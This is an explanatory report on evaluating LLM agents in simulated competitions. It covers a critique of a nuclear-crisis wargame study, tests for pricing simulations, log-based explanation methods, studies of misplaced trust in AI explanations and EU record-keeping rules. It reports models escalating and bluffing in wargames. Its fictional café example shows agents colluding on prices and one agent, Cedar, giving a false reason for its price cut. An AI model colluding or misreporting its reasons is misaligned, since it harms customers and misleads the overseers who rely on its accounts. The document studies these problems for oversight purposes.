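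It is less certain that the deadline caused the change, as Payne acknowledges, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. One scenario with a deadline included a warning that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the deadline's effect from the effects of these other differences. Repeating each scenario more times would also help, since there were only 21 games across seven scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran the same prompt again.

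The accident rule also affects how to interpret the behavior of GPT-5.2, which twice ended up in strategic nuclear war only because the software had raised its choice. In one of these games, it announced an action worth 725 points and chose exactly that, but the software raised it to 1,000. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for bluffing to launch a surprise attack in that game, but the software caused the mismatch between the announced action and the actual one on that turn.

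Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it often described unpredictability as a strategy. This came partly from the role, since the prompts described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable and dramatic, and Claude wrote in similar terms when it played that leader. The model still mattered, because GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, but says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

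### Why the games say little about states

Payne goes further and uses the games to test theories about how states behave. One theory predicts that a rising power will act before its opportunity passes, and Payne counts the models' remarks about a closing window as support. But Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude was repeating its instructions, so the remark provides little evidence about rising powers. It also shows that Claude was treating the crisis as a written scenario.

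The rules favoured escalation too. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The score did not include lives or cities. Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, but a player that conceded while its rival pressed on lost territory, and the models could see this from earlier turns. A version of the game that rewards both sides for avoiding war would show how much of the aggression came from the models.

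Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The true share may be lower, because the figure appears to count every action worth at least 450 points, including two threats worth 850 and 950. Even so, the result is far from the historical record. Payne suggests that the world may have been lucky since 1945. Luck could easily explain the record if each crisis carried a 20% risk of nuclear use, since three such crises would pass without it about half the time. But the chance would be only about 1 in 8,000 if the risk were 95%, which is too low for luck to be a plausible explanation.

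The deterrence results need similar care. Opponents backed down after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, a category that includes mere signals, but Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave the 25% as the response when an enemy "used nuclear weapons". For actions at 450 points or more, the figure is 18% in the main text and 14% in the appendix. A government cannot infer from any of these figures how a real opponent would respond, because no people took part. Payne notes that in an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same simulated crisis.

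King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* presents the study as an insight into "machine psychology", and the evidence supports that reading much better than it supports conclusions about real states. A defence ministry considering one of these models as an adviser has good reason to test it under deadlines, but no good reason to change its view of a rival state because of these results.

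### What to ask for before using a simulation

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to let two of four sellers merge, and a consultant offers a simulation with LLM agents. In the pricing study mentioned at the start of this section, agents charged more when there were three of them than when there were four. The regulator should ask the consultant to state the simulation's purpose, in particular whether it represents human managers or the pricing agents the sellers use. If it represents the pricing agents, the consultant should run the same models and prompts the sellers use.

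The next request is for a comparison with data not used to build the simulation. If the consultant adjusted the prompts until the simulation matched eight past mergers, matching those eight proves little. The simulation should also predict mergers that the consultant had set aside, preferably ones that took place after the models' training data ends. For pricing agents, the equivalent is a comparison with logs of their real operation. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of behaviour as well as the average.

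Researchers should also run a simpler model through the same test. If the simulation misses the actual price changes by an average of 6 percentage points and a textbook formula misses them by 5, the LLM agents cost more to run and are less accurate. Taillandier and colleagues require LLM agents to improve on simpler models before anyone uses the agents to explain a social phenomenon. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has validated.

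Finally, the claim should have limits that match the evidence. Taillandier and colleagues set them according to use.

| Use of LLM agents | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Training exercises and games | Valuable, with safeguards against false information |
| Looking for hypotheses | Defensible if results hold across seeds, wordings and models, and real data could refute them |
| Explaining causes | Only inside a model with explicit, tested rules |
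| Precise forecasts | Not supported |

On this basis, the consultant could say that these agents charged more with three sellers than with four, and that the regulator should look for the same pattern in real markets that have lost a seller. The consultant could not say that the merger will raise prices by a certain percentage.

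## Reporting to organisers, regulators and the people affected

Few officials would read all the reasoning that the models wrote in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. A language model could summarise it quickly, but readers could not spot the summary's mistakes without checking the log. A report that people are meant to rely on therefore has to be short and cite the record that supports each statement.

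### From a log to a report

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for writing such reports. A language model writes the final explanation using only an intermediate report, not the raw log. The intermediate report cites the log entries that support its statements.

To build the intermediate report, software converts the log into a uniform sequence of actions and observations. A language model then splits the agent's goal into requirements that a reader can check one at a time. For each step, the model proposes labels for whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence that it is. The evidence can come from the agent, such as a written reflection, or from outside, such as a search result. Fixed rules discard any proposed label that doesn't cite a suitable log entry,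 then flag the requirements where the agent's behaviour doesn't match the evidence.

Suppose an agent has to find a supplier that charges less than $1 and delivers by Friday. A supplier quotes $0.90 without mentioning delivery, and the agent places an order. The agent has treated both requirements as settled, but the log contains evidence only for the one about price. The first row of the table shows how the method would label the delivery requirement, and the other rows show variations.

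| Agent acts as if delivery is settled | Evidence in its own notes | Evidence from the supplier | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded (mismatch) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded (match) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded (match) |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence (mismatch) |

The "self-grounded" label is too lenient for a competition, because the method can count an agent's order as supported even if the agent wrote "they can deliver by Friday" without any basis. An organiser should list such cases separately, as decisions supported only by the agent's own claims.

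The method also treats every requirement as either settled or open. This works for a delivery date, but a poker player usually has to act without knowing whether an opponent is bluffing. Many sensible bets would look ungrounded unless the organiser wrote the requirements as probabilities, such as "the chance of winning is above 25%".

### How accurate the reports were

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 logs from agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. None of these agents faced a rival, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on competing agents.

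Human annotators wrote reference reports for 32 of the logs. The method's reports matched 82% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6% for reports that the same model wrote in a single step. One wrong detail, such as a wrong citation, made a whole entry count as missed, so the 6% doesn't mean that almost everything in the single-step reports was false. The method did worst (64%) on a set of logs that contained mostly the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools, which is another reason to log more than what the agent writes.

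People rated all 32 of the method's final explanations at least partly faithful to the log, compared with 54% of those the model wrote directly from the log. For overall quality, 97% of the method's explanations got a positive rating, compared with 31% of the direct ones. The direct approach also failed on every attempt for 99 of the 548 logs, with up to 20 attempts each, partly because some logs were too long for the model.

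The researchers used another language model to judge the explanations on a larger scale. In 416 comparisons of overall quality, it rated the method's explanation higher 206 times and the direct one higher once, with 209 ties. But it was much more lenient than people, approving 83% of the direct explanations that both rated, while people approved 22%.

The judge was more useful when it checked the explanations for faithfulness against the method's intermediate report. It then caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people had called unfaithful, but it also flagged about 20 that people had accepted. An organiser could use such a judge to decide which explanations a person should reread.

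Reports that cover many matches need similar references. *Insights Generator* (2026) instructs a model to attach a log identifier and an exact quotation to each piece of evidence, to state how common a pattern is, and not to generalise from fewer than 20 logs. A claim that an agent usually cuts its price after losing customers would then include a count and quoted examples.

### Explaining strategy, situation and signals

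When agents are rivals, an account of requirements and evidence leaves out much of what matters. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) study games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. They argue that an explanation should cover three levels. The strategic level concerns how the agent's payoff depends on the other players' decisions. The situational level concerns whether the state of the game gives particular players reason to cooperate or compete. The diplomatic level concerns what an action conveys to the other players.

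Their methods rely on simulation. One explains an action by simulating the next turn many times with that action fixed and averaging the estimated payoffs for each player. In an example from the board game Diplomacy, Austria attacks Venice while helping Turkey stop Italy from taking Constantinople. By these estimates, the move is friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy. A second method shows the other players' most likely moves.

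A third method measures how closely two players' interests align. It simulates the game without fixing any action and calculates the correlation between their payoffs. Here are four invented continuations of a pricing game.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | $20 | $40 | $60 | $80 | – |
| B's profit | $30 | $20 | $50 | $60 | 0.85 |
| C's profit | $60 | $70 | $30 | $40 | −0.71 |

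If agent A tends to do well when B does and badly when C does, an explanation would present B as a potential partner and C as an opponent. In Diplomacy, these rankings of friends and enemies agreed with human players' rankings about as well as two human players agreed with each other.

In a pricing game, the correlation between sellers' profits can make rivals look like partners, because a busy day raises every seller's profit. An organiser can avoid this by keeping customer demand the same in every simulation. The payoff estimates show whom an action helps or harms, but not how the other agents interpret it. For example, a rival may take an accidental price cut as an attack.

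To find an LLM agent's most likely move, Orner and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable next token each time. This sometimes produced outcomes that were unlikely at the normal setting. Sampling the agent many times at its normal setting and reporting how often it chose each action would be safer.

### What people did with these explanations

Orner and colleagues tested the explanations on 23 Diplomacy players. Each player saw a stronger and a weaker strategy for each of three positions and rated them before and after reading an explanation. Across all methods, 65% became more willing to choose the stronger strategy and none became less willing. For the weaker strategy, 57% became less willing and 13% became more willing. 41% said they better understood how their preferred strategy would affect friends and enemies.

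A second study used a game in which three GPT-4 agents exchange private messages and then accuse or clear one another of a robbery. After reading the explanation, the 33 participants moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%. Their view of which agent was friendlier shifted in the direction the researchers expected in 59% of cases.

These results show that people follow the explanations, but not that they can tell good ones from bad, because nobody received a misleading one. "Stronger" meant having a higher expected payoff, which the explanations also displayed, except in the part of the Diplomacy study that showed only likely moves. The second study excluded five people who said they did not understand the explanations, so it probably overstates how useful the explanations would be to the public.

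### Better judgement or more confidence

A stricter test includes wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not check them without help.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
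|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that traces increased acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures fit that conclusion better for one-sided arguments. Showing arguments both for and against an answer protected people best from accepting wrong ones. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

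The participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated the actual reasoning trace least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer and the one-sided arguments most helpful, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

Omissions in a report are particularly hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read a model's reasoning about a moral question. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but hardly changed their trust in the model. A report should therefore state what is missing, such as a requirement with no supporting evidence.

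*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that sets out the agent's assumptions and, like the method of Vineis and colleagues, the task's requirements. Twelve people used it to check a web-browsing agent's work. They found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by calling the agent's process "reasonable". With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

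Examples of play may help people more than descriptions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man program, which was not a language model, was pursuing. People answered correctly 53% of the time when shown videos of what the program had done in similar situations, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right 35% of the time when shown a forecast of its rewards, mostly because one goal was easy to recognise, and their accuracy with two explanations of its next move was close to guessing. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not predict whether they identified the goal correctly.

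Explanations do not always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence at 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 whether or not they had received an explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that, in the wider research, explanations improved performance in some settings and encouraged uncritical agreement in others.

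An organiser should therefore test a report format before using it. One group of readers could receive full reports, some with planted errors, while another receives only the results. If the first group is more confident but no better at spotting wrong conclusions, the organiser needs to change the format. The same test is worth running on LLM auditors, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that the trace an agent presents to them is "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence".

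### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains duties on transparency, logging and explanation. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains. This duty could cover a pricing agent that chats with real customers but would not cover agents that deal only with one another.

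Under the logging duty set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Users of these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs and outputs are not enough when people and AI work together. An organiser following this argument would also record who approved or overruled an agent's decision.

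The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules, including the logging duty, until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

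The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a lender might state that an agent recommended refusing a loan, an employee confirmed the refusal, and the applicant's existing debts were the main reason.

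It is less clear when this right starts. The amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, the right depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed part. The research programme AlgoSoc points out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right, which may limit the new one's practical effect.

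Most of the competitions described so far fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not playing poker, setting soft drink prices or trading shares. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Algorithmic trading has separate rules. Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to keep records that let the authorities check their compliance. The authorities can also ask for a description of a firm's strategies and limits. High-frequency traders must store a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancelled ones. The directive does not specifically require firms to keep a model's reasoning for each trade. A contest with simulated portfolios falls outside these rules because it involves no real orders.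 Whether the rules cover a live contest such as Alpha Arena depends on who places the orders and what they trade.

### Deciding what to disclose

A full log lets outsiders check a report, but it may also expose an entrant's strategy, customers' personal data, or a weakness that rivals could exploit. Organisers can limit this exposure in several ways.

| Option | Who can check the report | Main drawback |
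|---|---|---|
| Release the log after a delay | Anyone, but only later | Entrants who reuse the same agent remain exposed, and affected people may need answers sooner |
| Give the log only to auditors | The auditors | Everyone else has to trust them |
| Publish a summary with references to selected log entries | Anyone, for the entries released | The organiser chooses the entries |

These options work best together. An organiser could publish the summary immediately, give auditors the full log and release the rest when the entrants retire their agents. Auditors could also choose a random sample of decisions to publish, so that the organiser does not select all the evidence.

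If the organiser delays releasing the log, someone could alter it in the meantime. To make any change detectable, the organiser can publish a hash of the log on the day of the match. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. When the log is released, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If the two are the same, the log has not changed since the match day, but it may have been incomplete or inaccurate to begin with.

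*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) is an example of partial disclosure. For the commercial models tested, the public files contain tables of results and edited lists of the stored replies, but not the models' original text. Other researchers can therefore check calculations based on the tables, but not whether the models' words support the paper's conclusions about how the models reasoned.

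Reports that contain personal data or reveal an agent's weaknesses need extra care. Replacing customers' names with codes may not be enough if their messages still identify them. If an audit finds that an agent accepts any invoice marked "urgent", the organiser should tell the entrant before publishing the finding and set a publication date, as security researchers do with software flaws.

### A sample report

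The report below is about a fictional contest and labels every statement. "Logged" statements come directly from the record, "inferred" statements are conclusions the organiser drew from records or tests, and "self-reported" statements are an agent's own account. The record contradicts one agent's self-reported reason.

**Café pricing contest: final report**

| Statement | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
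| Three agents, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sold coffee for 30 simulated days. Each cup cost them $1. Every day, 90 customers bought from the cheapest seller or split equally between sellers with the same lowest price. | Logged | Contest settings |
| Cedar won with a profit of $534. Alder and Birch made $471 each. | Logged | Accounts, day 30 |
| On day 11, Alder proposed a price of $1.80, and Birch and Cedar accepted. | Logged | Messages 11-2, 11-4 and 11-5 |
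| All three charged $1.20 up to day 11 and $1.80 from day 12 to day 20. | Logged | Prices, days 1–20 |
| The messages probably caused the price rise. | Inferred | All three agents reached $1.80 in 36 of 40 replays with messages and 2 of 40 without |
| All three agents broke rule 4, which bans price agreements. | Inferred | Organiser's reading of the messages; entrants have 14 days to appeal |
| On day 21, Cedar cut its price to $1.70 and made $63, while the others sold nothing. They matched its price from day 22 to the end. | Logged | Prices and sales, days 21–30 |
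| Cedar cut its price to clear unsold stock. | Self-reported | Cedar's explanation, entry 21-C |
| Cedar had no unsold stock at the start of day 21. | Logged | Stock record, day 21 |
| Cedar may have planned the cut when it accepted the agreement, or decided on it later. | Inferred | Its notes do not mention a cut before day 21, and its provider withholds the full reasoning |
| The result does not show that Cedar is the best pricing agent. | Inferred | Cedar won 11 of 30 reruns with new random seeds; three equally good agents would average 10 each |
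| The contest does not predict prices in real cafés. | Inferred | Nobody has compared it with real sales |
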